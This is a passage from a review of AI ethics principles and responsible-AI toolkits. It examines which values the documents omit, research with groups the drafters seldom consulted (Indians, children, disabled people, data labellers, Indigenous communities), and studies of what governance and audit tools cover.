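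**Environmental impact.** Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in only 17% of the documents they read, and in some of those it referred to things like fairer societies or peace rather than the environment. Hagendorff found that documents often praise AI as a way of making society sustainable but ignore the energy it consumes, the mining of lithium and rare earths, and electronic waste. One of the 21 documents he reviewed, a 2018 report from the AI Now Institute in New York, discussed such hidden effects. His category "common good, sustainability, well-being" still includes 15 documents, because he counted any that expressed a general hope that AI will benefit humanity.

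Prominent texts are omitting the environment less often. UNESCO's recommendation makes the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems one of its basic values, the OECD gave the subject more weight in 2024, and the Dumfries House Principles include it. However, *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) found few tools that deal with energy use or carbon emissions.

AI principles documents are more likely to discuss workers who might lose their jobs to AI than the low-paid workers who label training data and screen disturbing content. The future of employment appeared in eight of Hagendorff's 21 documents, while "hidden costs", the category that covers labelling and screening work, appeared in one. In the 2019 count, the few references to solidarity mostly concerned job losses, and some called for a strong social safety net. Corrêa and colleagues found labour rights among the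 least mentioned of their 17 principles. A developer following a typical set of AI principles could therefore check its training data for bias without asking what the people who labelled it were paid.

**Remedy.** Jobin and colleagues placed remedy under justice, so their total of 68 documents for justice doesn't show how many dealt with remedy. Their discussion of justice cites eight documents on redress or remedy, and six others on the chance to appeal or challenge a decision. That makes 14 of the 84 documents, or one in six. The true number may be higher, since the citations may not be exhaustive. The 14 include documents from governments, data protection authorities, a union federation and civil society groups, but only one from an individual company, Google, although companies wrote 19 of the 84.

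Hagendorff found that only one of the 21 documents he reviewed, the Montréal Declaration, dealt with democratic control of AI and political deliberation about it. Twelve included human oversight or auditing, but the people who supervise a system usually start after someone else has decided to have it. Suppose a city plans to use facial recognition in its parks. To follow most AI principles, it would have to test the system on different ethnic groups, secure the images and put up signs, but it would not have to ask residents whether they want the cameras. After analysing several prominent statements, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) made a similar criticism in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, arguing that the drafters debated how to build AI well but took its arrival for granted.

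Corrêa and colleagues' figures cannot show whether this claim holds on a larger scale, because their category for democratic values also includes personal freedom and "technological sovereignty", a country's ability to supply its own technology. A document that promises users more choice therefore counts in the same category as one that demands a public vote.

**Animals.** None of the categories counted by Jobin, Hagendorff or Corrêa is about animals, so their counts don't show how often documents mention them. Corrêa and colleagues include the well-being of non-human life in their definition of sustainability. Jobin and colleagues found the aim of benefiting "all sentient creatures" in one document, the Montréal text whose wording Munn ridicules as meaningless. The philosophers Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse (2022) argue in *AI Ethics: The Case for Including Animals* that the omission is serious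 because AI already affects animals, for instance when factory farms use it to monitor and manage them. Such a farm could follow a principle of transparency towards its staff and customers while using the system to keep more animals in worse conditions. If an animal's suffering matters in itself, a principle of avoiding harm to people leaves out this harm. In a later paper, *Blind Spots in AI Ethics* (2022), Hagendorff also criticises the field for considering only humans.

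Claims that a subject is absent from principle documents need checking against the documents. Hagendorff wrote in 2019 that none of the 21 documents in his sample discussed existential threats or a malevolent artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a human's). But the sample included OpenAI's Charter, which is about artificial general intelligence and how to develop it safely, and the Asilomar principles, which call for planning against existential risks.

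### Do drafters prefer values they can calculate?

Hagendorff's explanation for the pattern is that the values named most often are those for which engineers have developed, or could develop, technical fixes. A programmer can compute a fairness measure or add differential privacy, but there is no comparable procedure for social cohesion. If he is right, documents should most often name the values that have the most measures.

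For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues searched computing research, mainly from 2017 to 2023, for measures of how well an AI system respects each of the eleven values in the 2019 count. They found 791 measures in 257 articles. In the table below, "few" marks six values that together have only about 60 measures.

| Value | Documents that name it, of 84 (Jobin and colleagues) | Measures for it, of 791 (Rismani and colleagues) |
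|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 167 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 367 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | few |
| Responsibility | 60 | few |
| Privacy | 47 | 112 |
| Doing good | 41 | few |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | few |
| Trust | 28 | 84 |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17 |
| Dignity | 13 | few |
| Solidarity | 6 | few |

The hypothesis fits transparency, fairness and privacy, which rank high in both columns, and dignity and solidarity, which rank low in both. Avoiding harm may be only an apparent exception. Engineers have many tests of safety and security, and a search for measures of ethical principles could easily miss tests that their inventors did not describe that way.

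Responsibility is an exception. Hagendorff lists accountability among the values easiest to express mathematically, but the technical work he cites for it is about explaining a model's output. Explanation is only one part of accountability as Bovens defines it, and calculation cannot provide the other parts.

Sustainability is an exception of the opposite kind, because few documents mention it and few researchers proposed measures for it, although researchers can measure a system's electricity use and estimate its carbon emissions from the training time, hardware and location. Another exception in Hagendorff's own table is "common good, sustainability, well-being", which is about as hard to calculate as anything on his list but appears in 15 documents, as many as transparency and more than explainability, which appears in ten.

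Values that can be calculated do not always appear in the documents, and vague values can appear often. Even where the two columns match, the documents may have come before the measures. Rismani and colleagues say that high-level principles largely shaped the measures, which would mean that researchers built fairness measures partly because so many organisations had promised fairness.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. Many organisations already had legal duties on privacy and discrimination, so they risked little by naming them. Scandals may also have mattered. Corrêa and colleagues found that the leading values changed from year to year, with accountability first in 2017 and transparency in 2018. They connect such changes to events like the 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants, and the Cambridge Analytica affair of 2018. Cost could explain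 the omissions, since paying data labellers more or compensating people for harm is expensive, although companies constantly name privacy, which is also expensive to protect.

Hagendorff also connects the pattern to gender. He draws on the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who argued that men tend to approach moral problems through abstract justice and women through care and relationships. Women made up 37% of the named authors in his sample, and 31% without the three AI Now reports, which paid the most attention to AI's social and ecological setting. Corrêa and colleagues found a similar share, 34%, among the authors they could identify, inferring gender from first names, though two thirds of their documents named no author. The imbalance is clear, but there is only weak evidence that it determined the choice of values. The AI Now reports all come from one organisation, and each is 11,000 to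 26,000 words long, which leaves far more room for context than a company's one-page list.

A developer who has a measure also needs to know when a result is bad enough to act on, but only 213 of the 791 measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Rismani and colleagues also found no study that had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or a dataset, to harm that a user later experienced.

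## Research with people whom the documents leave out

Toolkits commonly protect people through individual consent, in which each person decides whether an organisation may use their data, and through group comparison, the method behind fairness measures such as the impact ratio. Consent protects people when they understand the request, they can refuse it without serious harm, and their data affects no one else. Group comparison requires reliable records of group membership, and members similar enough for an average to describe them. Research on people whom drafters of AI principles seldom consulted has found many situations in which neither protection works.

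### India

Few sets of AI principles come from outside Europe and North America, and much of the research on fairness measures relies on American law and categories. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) asked whether those measures suit India. The team, all at Google, interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts with 10 to 30 years' experience working with marginalised communities or on social justice. They also studied news reports, policy documents and the automated systems India had introduced since 2009.

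Caste is a ranked social identity that people inherit at birth. Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, make up about 17% of India's population. A fairness check that compares races and sexes leaves caste out, and a developer who wants to add it will find it in few datasets. American researchers can often estimate someone's race from a surname and a postcode. This is harder to do for caste in India. Surnames there often reveal caste, but Sambasivan and colleagues knew of no large public dataset of Indian names, and one postcode may contain both slums and expensive houses. The developer could ask people their caste, but the answers could also be used to discriminate against them.

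Many people were missing from the data. About half of Indians, mainly women, rural people and Adivasis (the country's Indigenous peoples), had no internet access at the time. Some apps map dangerous areas to help keep women safe. Many of the experts worried that middle-class users supplied most of the reports to these apps and tended to mark slums and Dalit and Muslim areas as unsafe, which could lead the police to patrol those areas more heavily.

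Fairness measures also assume that each record belongs to one person. Indian women often borrow phones, and one interviewee had studied women who took out and repaid loans in male relatives' names because they expected the credit scoring to be biased. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applications in men's names and 30 of 50 in women's names. Both rates are 60%, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if 20 of the applications in men's names came from women who expected a refusal, the women's rate covers only those who applied in their own names. Adjusting the model would not correct this, because the records list the other 20 women as men.

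Consent was also a problem. A villager may answer a local data collector's questions because they personally trust and respect the collector, but that trust and respect do not extend to a company that later trains a model on the answers. In door-to-door surveys, the male head of the household often answered for the women, and the collector recorded his answers as theirs.

The experts thought Indian users had almost no recourse. One described a blind passenger who wanted to pay electronically for a ride. The driver insisted on cash and left, and the passenger had no way to report it. Local officials had often helped poor people sort out problems with public services, but automation removed many of those officials. Another interviewee explained that when a central server stops a family's welfare payments, people "don't know who to go to to fix the problem". A perfectly fair model would not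 help this family, because they would still have no forum in which to question the decision.

Nearly all the interviewees discussed India's reservations, the constitutional quotas for Dalits, Adivasis and other groups, as a local basis for fairness. A developer following this approach would check whether each group received its share of the places, even if selection rates differed between groups. However, Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adapting fairness measures to India could be "window dressing" if nothing else changes.

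The interviewees, a third of whom lived outside India, were experts speaking about other people's lives. Internet access has spread since 2021, so the data probably leaves out fewer people now. The problems with shared phones and lack of recourse do not depend on how advanced the model is, and the authors expected some of them in other countries too.

### Children

From 2019 to 2021, UNICEF, the UN agency for children, reviewed national AI strategies and major ethical guidelines. According to UNICEF's *AI for children*, most mentioned children only in passing, and national policies mainly discussed preparing them for jobs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also reviewed guidelines, without child participants, and reached a similar conclusion in *Challenges and opportunities in translating ethical AI principles into practice for children*. They write that in many of the texts, "socially vulnerable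 groups" could replace "children" without much change in meaning.

Global Issues' *Children are turning to AI for homework* (2026) reports UNICEF's estimate, based on data from ten countries, that at least 20 million children have used AI. About two million of them have asked it for advice about their worries.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child defines a child as anyone under 18, which includes both toddlers and people old enough to work, so an average for "children" describes very few of them. Age bands help, but Wang and colleagues point out that children of the same age differ greatly in ability, maturity and experience. Comparing children with adults can also set the wrong goal, which is to treat them equally. A chatbot might give a seven-year-old and an adult the same confident answer, but the seven-year-old is less able to doubt it. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* recommends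 adapting a system's tone and authority to the child's stage of development.

Developers of children's AI seldom measure whether it serves children's interests. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 188 AI systems for children, almost all of which were evaluated only on technical measures such as accuracy. A school's web filter that blocks 99% of sexual material might score very well but also prevent a teenager from finding advice about sexual abuse. To learn whether the filter serves that teenager's interests, the developer would have to find out what teenagers use the web for.

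The usual way to handle children's consent is to ask a parent. Wang and colleagues found that AI guidelines rarely discuss how parents should decide. The few that discuss families, including UNICEF's, tend to assume that parents know more about technology than their children, which is often untrue. Parents may also have interests of their own. A mother might welcome an app that reports her son's messages to her, and the son might have good reasons to object. Wang and colleagues want guidance on how parents and children can decide together. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* instead holds that children cannot meaningfully consent to extensive data collection, so developers should collect and keep less data.

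Consent does not protect children from AI-generated sexual images, because the child pictured may never have used the system. UNICEF USA reports UNICEF's warning that too many AI models lack adequate safeguards, and that the danger grows when social media platforms build in image generators. Companion chatbots carry another risk. In *Beyond algorithms*, Vosloo and Aptel (2025) write that cases of AI systems having sexual exchanges with children need urgent action.

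The third version of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, from 2025, covers AI companions and AI-generated sexual images. Some of its ten requirements, such as privacy and non-discrimination, are familiar from other AI principles. Others are specific to children, including support for their development and their inclusion in decisions about AI. The guidance also covers child labour in the AI supply chain. UNICEF drew on a study of children and caregivers in twelve countries, so children contributed evidence, but experts had a large part in the drafting.

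The guidance is voluntary, but the Convention behind it legally binds the countries that have ratified it. ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025) notes that the UN committee overseeing the Convention already treats AI as part of the digital environment in which children's rights apply. The statement still calls for further guidance on how governments should regulate AI. UNICEF acknowledges having little evidence on how AI affects children's social, emotional and cognitive development, so even a developer who wants to act in children's best interests may not know how.

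### Disabled people

Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 blind and low-vision people in the summer of 2024 for *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*. Ten were unemployed, and several had applied for more than ten jobs in the past year. Their main complaint was that an automated filter could reject them before a human saw their application.

One participant gave the example of a question about whether the applicant drives. A recruiter might see that the job hardly involves driving and call an applicant who answered no, but a program might reject everyone who gave that answer. Other participants believed that screening programs judged the layout of a CV, which these participants could not see and so could not easily correct. Many AI principles call for human oversight, but an overseer who sees only the applicants that the program has passed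 cannot notice the ones it wrongly rejected.

Some participants used AI to get past employers' filters. They asked ChatGPT which keywords an employer's system might look for, or pasted a job advertisement into a program that counted its most frequent words. The tools also made mistakes about participants, such as when LinkedIn's writing assistant credited one woman with programming languages she did not know.

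Imteyaz and colleagues did not examine any employer's system, so the interviews cannot show that a program rejected anyone because of a disability. One participant thought automated filters had made the job search harder for everyone. But the participants had good reason to be suspicious, because earlier research had found that some CV screeners marked applicants down for disability-related achievements.

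An employer that wants to check its program by comparing groups must first define those groups. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025), a paper on fairness research, points out that disabled people may have more differences than similarities. A blind applicant may need a form that works with a screen reader, and an autistic applicant may need an interview that does not judge eye contact. Many people also have several disabilities. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study of how disabled people use AI assistants, 12 participants ticked 26 categories of disability between them.

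Suppose a screening program selects 30% of applicants without disabilities and 28 out of 100 disabled applicants. The impact ratio is 0.93, which looks reassuring. But ten of the 100 are blind, and the program has rejected all ten because it cannot read the files their software produces. Counting blind applicants separately could reveal this. If each had a 30% chance of selection, all ten would be rejected by chance only about 3% of the time, so the employer would have grounds for concern. But a smaller employer might have just two blind applicants, and both would be rejected by chance about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). That employer would learn almost nothing from the numbers and would learn more by asking a blind person to try the form.

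Comparing groups may also miss what people mean by fairness. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants chose fairness measures for an AI system. They most often picked counterfactual fairness (31 times), which tests whether the system would have made the same decision about a person if, say, their sex had been different. They chose a custom definition 28 times, and 20 participants used different measures for different characteristics. AI experts more often choose group measures, which are easier to apply and more common in legal work.

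Consent to automated hiring is rarely free, because an applicant who refuses the screening usually loses the chance of the job. Employers may offer adjustments, but applicants normally have to disclose a condition to get them. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), which combines interviews with Reddit posts, found many people reluctant to disclose. One had stopped disclosing their condition because the adjustments had not helped or had worked against them. Another, who has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), described a company's instruction to look at the camera throughout an interview. The Reddit posts are anonymous and their writers chose to complain, so the posts are evidence of the kinds of problem that occur but not of how common those problems are.

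When developers do involve disabled people, they often ask only for training data or for comments on a nearly finished product, according to *Cripping AI* (2026). By then they have decided what to build and what data to collect.

### Workers who label data or whom AI monitors

Most fairness checks miss the workers who prepare training data, because these workers do not appear in a system's outputs. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada studied three labelling platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, using 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. The instructions reflected the clients' view of the world, and workers who badly needed the money had little choice but to follow them. A developer who looks for bias in the labellers' personal opinions may therefore miss bias that the client wrote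 into the instructions.

The harm to labellers can be severe. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, through the contractor Sama, for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Their labels helped make ChatGPT safer for its users, so a developer could present this work as evidence that it follows a principle of safety.

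Other workers have AI used on them. Some of Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees said that in cities such as Panchkula and Nagpur, sanitation workers, many of them Dalits, had to wear trackers with a camera, a microphone and GPS. Some women avoided using the toilet because they feared the camera would record them. Others waited for the battery to run out before going home.

The usual checks would not have revealed this harm. If the trackers recorded men and women with equal accuracy, a comparison between the sexes would have shown no problem. The workers could hardly refuse consent when their supervisors, often from dominant castes, controlled their jobs. A rule against cameras, or a union able to negotiate one, would have protected them better.

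*Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025), a review of research on how organisations try to use AI responsibly, describes a proposal to write fair pay for labellers into contracts between the companies in an AI supply chain. This would be easier to enforce than a principle, because a customer could hold its supplier to the contract. But labellers are not usually parties to such contracts, so they would depend on the customer to enforce the terms.

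### Indigenous communities and collective privacy

Most privacy law protects individuals, but many Indigenous communities hold that some information, such as a language, a family history or knowledge of a place, belongs to a group. Te Mana Raraunga, a network that promotes Māori control over Māori data in New Zealand, published principles in 2018 under which organisations should balance an individual's privacy rights against those of the person's groups, and in some contexts put the group's rights first. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a survey of AI governance tools, describes the New Zealand Ministry of Social Development's process for protecting privacy throughout an algorithm's life as culturally sensitive.

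Collective privacy is a group's interest in controlling what others learn about it and do with that knowledge, even when nobody can identify any individual member. A dispute that predates today's AI shows why it matters. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers, believing it was for diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. Removing the donors' names could not have prevented this harm, because the findings were about the tribe. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the samples.

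Individual consent would have been inadequate even if the researchers had explained everything, because a donor who agrees to genetic research also discloses something about relatives who have refused. Differential privacy does not solve the problem either. It protects individuals, and leaving out one member would hardly change a finding about a whole tribe. An analysis could therefore meet a strict standard of differential privacy and still reveal what the tribe wanted to keep private.

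Comparing a system's performance across groups can even lead developers towards an outcome that a community opposes. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has collected recordings of the Māori language and refuses to hand them over to large technology companies. In 2023 its staff objected that OpenAI had trained Whisper, a speech recognition model, partly on Māori speech from the web. A developer comparing Whisper's accuracy in Māori and English would find a large gap, and would naturally try to narrow it by gathering more Māori recordings. Greater accuracy would not resolve the broadcaster's objection, which was about who had the authority to use the language and who would profit from it.

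The CARE principles for Indigenous data, which Ruster summarises, address this question of authority. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples themselves judge the benefits and harms by their own values. CARE complements the FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset that anyone can download could meet the FAIR principles and still violate CARE.

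Ruster also looks at Indigenous Australian technology, including Baiame's Ngunnhu, the ancient fish traps on the Barwon River at Brewarrina in New South Wales. People arranged stones to guide fish into small ponds, where the fish stayed fresh until large gatherings needed food. Aboriginal Lore governed how people used the traps and what they owed to one another and to the river. Settler regulation and poor management later disrupted this system. Ruster presents the traps as technology whose makers considered responsibility from the beginning, whereas an AI company might add an ethics review to a nearly finished product.

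The comparison is limited when it comes to accountability, because the communities that built the traps also ate the fish and lived beside the river, so they felt the effects of any mistake. An AI developer usually sells to strangers and needs some outside pressure to take their interests into account. Ruster reports one suggestion that would add a little of that pressure. Contracts for AI systems built with and for Indigenous users could include a clause letting the community end the contract if the system conflicts with its culture.

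Disability organisations have also tried to control data collectively. For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or vision impairments. Each organisation collected 400 photographs to help AI image generators portray its community better, and had agreed to publish them. The researchers interviewed the three project leads, taught them about copyright, and gave them a worksheet for building a licence. A lead could allow uses such as education, forbid others such as pornography and surveillance, and add a statement of the community's values.

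These organisations had reason to worry about misuse. People have used image generators to create fictitious influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content through them. Such pictures degrade people with Down syndrome as a group, even though the women in them do not exist and so nobody's consent was ignored.

The worksheet made the choices easier to understand, but concerns remained about monitoring and enforcing the licences. A community has to discover that a developer has used its photographs, and then it may have to pay for a lawsuit. Under CC0, one of the two standard licences on the worksheet, the owner gives up almost all rights, so adding a ban on surveillance would contradict the licence.

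A data trust might be stronger, because a trustee would have a duty to manage the data in the community's interests. Yet Choksi and colleagues note that people cannot currently transfer some of their EU data protection rights to a trustee, including the right to have data erased. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and vote on its use, which gives them more direct control, though a member who loses the vote may still object to the result.

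### Who speaks for a group

Collective control always requires somebody to decide for the group. In Choksi and colleagues' study, the three project leads made the final decisions about their datasets, and two of them belonged to the disability community they represented. The leads knew their organisations well, but a study of three leads cannot show whether the people in the photographs would have chosen the same licences. Ruster warns that there is no single Indigenous perspective, so a company that consults one elder or one organisation has not consulted Indigenous people in general.

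Researchers also influence whose views they hear. Imteyaz and colleagues recruited English speakers who already used digital tools to look for work, which left out blind people who couldn't use these tools at all because the websites were inaccessible. Sambasivan and colleagues acknowledge that they themselves all came from privileged classes or castes. Larger surveys avoid some of these problems. UNICEF's research with 12,000 children and caregivers could measure differences in access, trust and exposure to risk across countries. But researchers using a questionnaire mostly learn about what they thought to ask, and few would have thought to ask sanitation workers whether they avoided using the toilet. They are more likely to discover such a problem through interviews, and can then use a survey to measure how common it is.

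Sometimes the people affected want incompatible things. Better representation of disabled people in training data could make AI more useful to them, but collecting that data could expose them to surveillance. Some of the blind job seekers wanted better AI tools to get past employers' filters, but the participant who worried about the driving question refused to use AI in her applications because she wanted employers to stop using it too.

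An LGBTQ+ activist interviewed by Sambasivan and colleagues described a facial recognition system outside women's toilets that was meant to protect women by detecting men who entered. The activist feared that it would expose transgender people to violence. A developer could consult women about their safety, find strong support for the system, and still put transgender women at risk. Consulting transgender women as well would reveal the conflict, but someone would still have to decide whether to install the cameras and answer to the people whose objections were overruled.

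## Reviews of what toolkits contain and whom they are for

A developer who wants to consult the people a system will affect may look for a toolkit that explains how. For *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) imitated this kind of search in May and June 2021 by following references in research papers and searching Google for phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit". They found 57 candidates and removed those that gave no specific guidance, were meant only for classrooms or showed little sign of use, along with a few others, which left 27. Each researcher read a third of these and picked out passages about values, users, the work required and the workplace. The three then grouped the passages into themes.

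Technology companies made or helped make 16 of the 27 toolkits. Universities contributed to six, non-profit organisations to six, and a single tech worker made one. Most are for developers, data scientists and designers. Only three are mainly for outsiders: one for civil society organisations, one for legal and policy advocates, and one for community groups. Wong and colleagues chose the toolkits for variety, so these numbers don't show how common each kind is. Madaio worked at Microsoft, whose staff helped make seven of the 27, but the paper criticises several of Microsoft's tools.

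### Advice to consult people, but little method

Many of the toolkits advise developers to involve people outside the team, but few explain how. Harms Modeling, a Microsoft exercise for predicting whom a product might hurt, lists "marginalized populations" among those to consider. It advises the team to seek more information from people who might be harmed but doesn't explain how to find them. According to its instructions, the exercise works best as a collaboration between developers, data scientists, designers, user researchers and business decision-makers, all of whom help to build the product.

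Community Jury, also from Microsoft, comes closer to a method. A product team holds discussions with people who represent those the technology would affect, and a "neutral user researcher" makes sure everyone is heard. Wong and colleagues note that the team must still work out who represents the community and what would make a researcher neutral. Suppose an employer holds such a jury about its screening program and recruits the members through its careers website. If blind applicants cannot use the website, none of them will be on the jury, and the employer may conclude that nobody has a problem with the program.

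Even when a toolkit includes outsiders, they usually supply or receive information and have no say in the design. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit, written for government agencies, recommends engaging the community on equal terms, "aware of and accounting for power". It does not suggest how an agency could do this with people whose benefits it controls.

The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, from the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington and its partners, gives community groups questions to ask officials and vendors about an automated system. This helps with one part of accountability as Bovens defines it, because a forum needs to know what to ask, but the toolkit can't oblige an official to answer.

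### Who has the power to act

Most of the toolkits are written as if a practitioner who notices a problem can do something about it. Deon, an ethics checklist for data scientists, is meant to remind "the developers that have influence over how data science gets done". The design firm IDEO's AI Ethics Cards encourage every team member to raise a "Pause flag" when a feature does not feel human-centred. A junior designer who raises the flag a week before a launch would want to know who has to respond and whether the delay could hurt her chances of promotion. Wong and colleagues found that the toolkits largely left out such questions. Only the Design Ethically Toolkit had resources to help employees organise at work, and it was also the only one made by a tech worker alone.

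A guide from the software company integrate.ai does deal with disagreement. It recommends that business goals and ethics checks both guide technical choices, and that executives settle stalemates. This at least identifies who decides, but executives also answer for revenue, so they have a reason to reject an engineer's objection when acting on it would be expensive.

Toolkits also differ in whose losses they emphasise. Fairlearn describes unfairness as harm to people. Other toolkits present ethics as a way for an organisation to manage legal, financial and reputational risk. Framing ethics as risk may persuade a manager who would ignore an appeal to justice, but it could also change which problems the organisation puts first. A minor fault that annoys journalists may be a greater risk to a company than a serious one that affects people who have no way to complain.

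Wong and colleagues recommend that toolkits help practitioners identify who holds power in their organisation and act together, including through unions. A toolkit cannot do all of this, because its maker cannot give another company's employees the authority to stop a launch. Technology companies, which made most of these toolkits, also have little reason to publish guides to organising against management.

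### Which aims have the most tools

The largest review, *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, covers each tool in much less detail. It counted the entries in the OECD's online catalogue, which had 938 on 17 July 2025. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness. Explainability, digital security and environmental sustainability were far behind. Transparency and fairness also ranked high in the counts of AI principles.

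The catalogue divides tools into technical ones, such as software libraries, procedural ones, such as checklists and template policies, and educational ones, such as courses. Educational tools were the least common. Technical tools mostly dealt with transparency, robustness and fairness, and procedural tools mostly dealt with transparency, privacy and fairness.

All of these results depend on the OECD's own labels, which the researchers did not check or recode. This matters most for explainability. A program that identifies which lines of a CV lowered an applicant's score, for example, both explains the decision and makes it more transparent. If the OECD labelled many such programs as transparency tools, the shortage of explainability tools is partly due to the labels. The catalogue is also only one collection, with its own rules about what to include.

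The number of tools for an aim is a poor guide to how well that aim is served, because one well-maintained library may help more teams than dozens of abandoned ones. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) identified 50 fairness projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found that some were much better maintained than others. A practitioner choosing among them therefore has fewer than 50 real options.

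### The empty cells

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, sorted 226 tools into a grid to find out which people and which stages of an AI system's life lack tools. They searched two research databases, added the tools from five earlier reviews, and kept those with concrete instructions. The grid has six rows for the people a tool addresses: leaders, designers, developers, the staff who test and install a system, its end users, and the communities it affects. Its nine columns are the stages, and one tool can occupy several cells. Two researchers labelled a small subset separately to check that they agreed, then divided up the rest. Their agreement on the subset was 0.88 for stages and 0.82 for people, where 1 is perfect agreement.

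The percentages in the table below cover only the 82 tools whose makers reported some kind of test of the tool.

| Stage | What it involves for a program that screens CVs | Share of the 82 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | Deciding whether to automate screening at all | 17% |
| Problem formulation | Deciding what the program should predict | 33% |
| Data collection | Gathering past applications | 50% |
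| Data processing | Cleaning the records | 54% |
| Statistical modelling | Training the model | 60% |
| Testing | Checking that the program runs properly | 48% |
| Validation | Checking accuracy and fairness against set criteria | 51% |
| Deployment | Fitting the scores into recruiters' decisions | 23% |
| Monitoring | Watching for problems once the program is in use | 27% |

The differences between user groups are larger. Of the 82 tools, 78% were for developers and 54% for designers, but only 18% were for organisational leaders. Nine tools (11%) were for end users and eight (10%) for affected communities. Some tools served more than one group.

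One cell was empty because no tested tool helps end users, such as recruiters using a screening program, judge whether the program is worth having. The corresponding cell for affected communities, such as the applicants, held only Community Jury, which leaves the team to find its own jurors.

Few tools exist for affected communities, and most of them are for monitoring. They include a browser extension that identifies who might be targeting someone with political advertisements, and a method for detecting whether a developer trained a model on a particular person's writing. Both can reveal a harm that has already happened, but they don't give the person a chance to refuse beforehand.

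The shortage at deployment matters because a fair model can still lead to unfair decisions. Kuehnert and colleagues cite research on a child abuse hotline where staff saw a program's assessment of each call. Senior staff were more likely than others to pass a case on for investigation. A fairness measure computed from the program's output would miss this difference, which arises after the program has finished.

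Some of the gaps come from the design of the grid. Kuehnert and colleagues placed each tool at the stage it is about, even if people use it later. For example, they count a model card under statistical modelling, although a customer would read it after the model's release. This makes the later stages look emptier than they are in practice. The researchers also left out tools for governments and policymakers, so the grid can't show whether regulators have the tools they need. An empty cell doesn't always need a new tool, either. Residents who want to decide whether their city should have facial recognition might get more from a public vote than from a toolkit.

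The OECD catalogue includes 24 trust marks, which are certificates that a system or company meets certain criteria. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* found that these marks most often deal with testing and operation, and seldom with planning or data collection. Kuehnert and colleagues, by contrast, found plenty of tools for data and few for operation. The findings are compatible because a certifier usually examines a finished system, while most of the tools in the grid help somebody build one. Both reviews found that the earliest decisions get little attention, so a certifier may discover that a fraud detector should never have been built only after the client has paid for it.

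The marks are intended mainly for data scientists, developers, business leaders and other employees, and rarely for policymakers or public bodies. There are only 24 marks, so a few new ones could change this pattern. The review has no comparable figures on stages or users for the other 914 entries.

### Tools for questioning a system from outside

Accountability requires someone who can question the team that built a system. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, looked for tools that could help auditors do this. They gathered tools from audit studies, news articles, government reports, legal files and interviews, then searched for more wherever they had few examples. By September 2023 they had 390 tools, which they sorted by the step or steps of an audit each one supports.

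Tools for setting and managing standards, including checklists, model cards and statements of principle, were by far the most common, with 194. Another 126, including Fairlearn, measure or explain a system's performance. Forty-five, such as databases of past incidents, help to discover harms, and 43 help to collect data about how a system treats people. Only 14 help people to organise or campaign after an audit finds harm, 13 give auditors access to a company's private data or models, and two help to communicate the results.

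Ojewale and colleagues follow Bovens's definition of accountability, and by that definition the tools are concentrated in the middle of the process. They give an auditor plenty of help in deciding that an impact ratio of 0.6 is too low, but much less in getting the data to calculate it or making anyone act on it.

Communication has the fewest specialised tools, with only two, but this is probably the least worrying shortage because an auditor can publish results in an ordinary report or take them to a newspaper. The shortage of tools for access is more serious, because an outsider cannot measure a system that its owner refuses to open. Software can't solve that problem unless a law or contract obliges the owner to cooperate.

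Nearly all 390 tools are in English and come from Western organisations. The researchers also tried the Chinese search engine Baidu and regional keywords and found no more tools, but they think their searches probably missed some.

### Tools that governments use

Governments use toolkits on their own systems, sometimes because a rule requires it. Kaye and Dixon's *Risky Analysis* examined 18 such tools from seven places, including Ghana, Dubai and Singapore. More than a third had critical flaws, according to *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Some tools did not suit the systems organisations used them on, and others had come into use without thorough vetting. Many lacked an explanation of what they were and how they worked. Judging whether the measures inside them are sound requires separate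 technical tests.

Kaye (2025), in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, compared how the governments of Canada, Chile and Singapore used their AI governance tools. Kaye looked at how officials interpreted a tool's measures and what interests and motives they brought to it, and concluded that governments should assess these tools properly before releasing them, but that some shortcomings may appear only when the tools are used.

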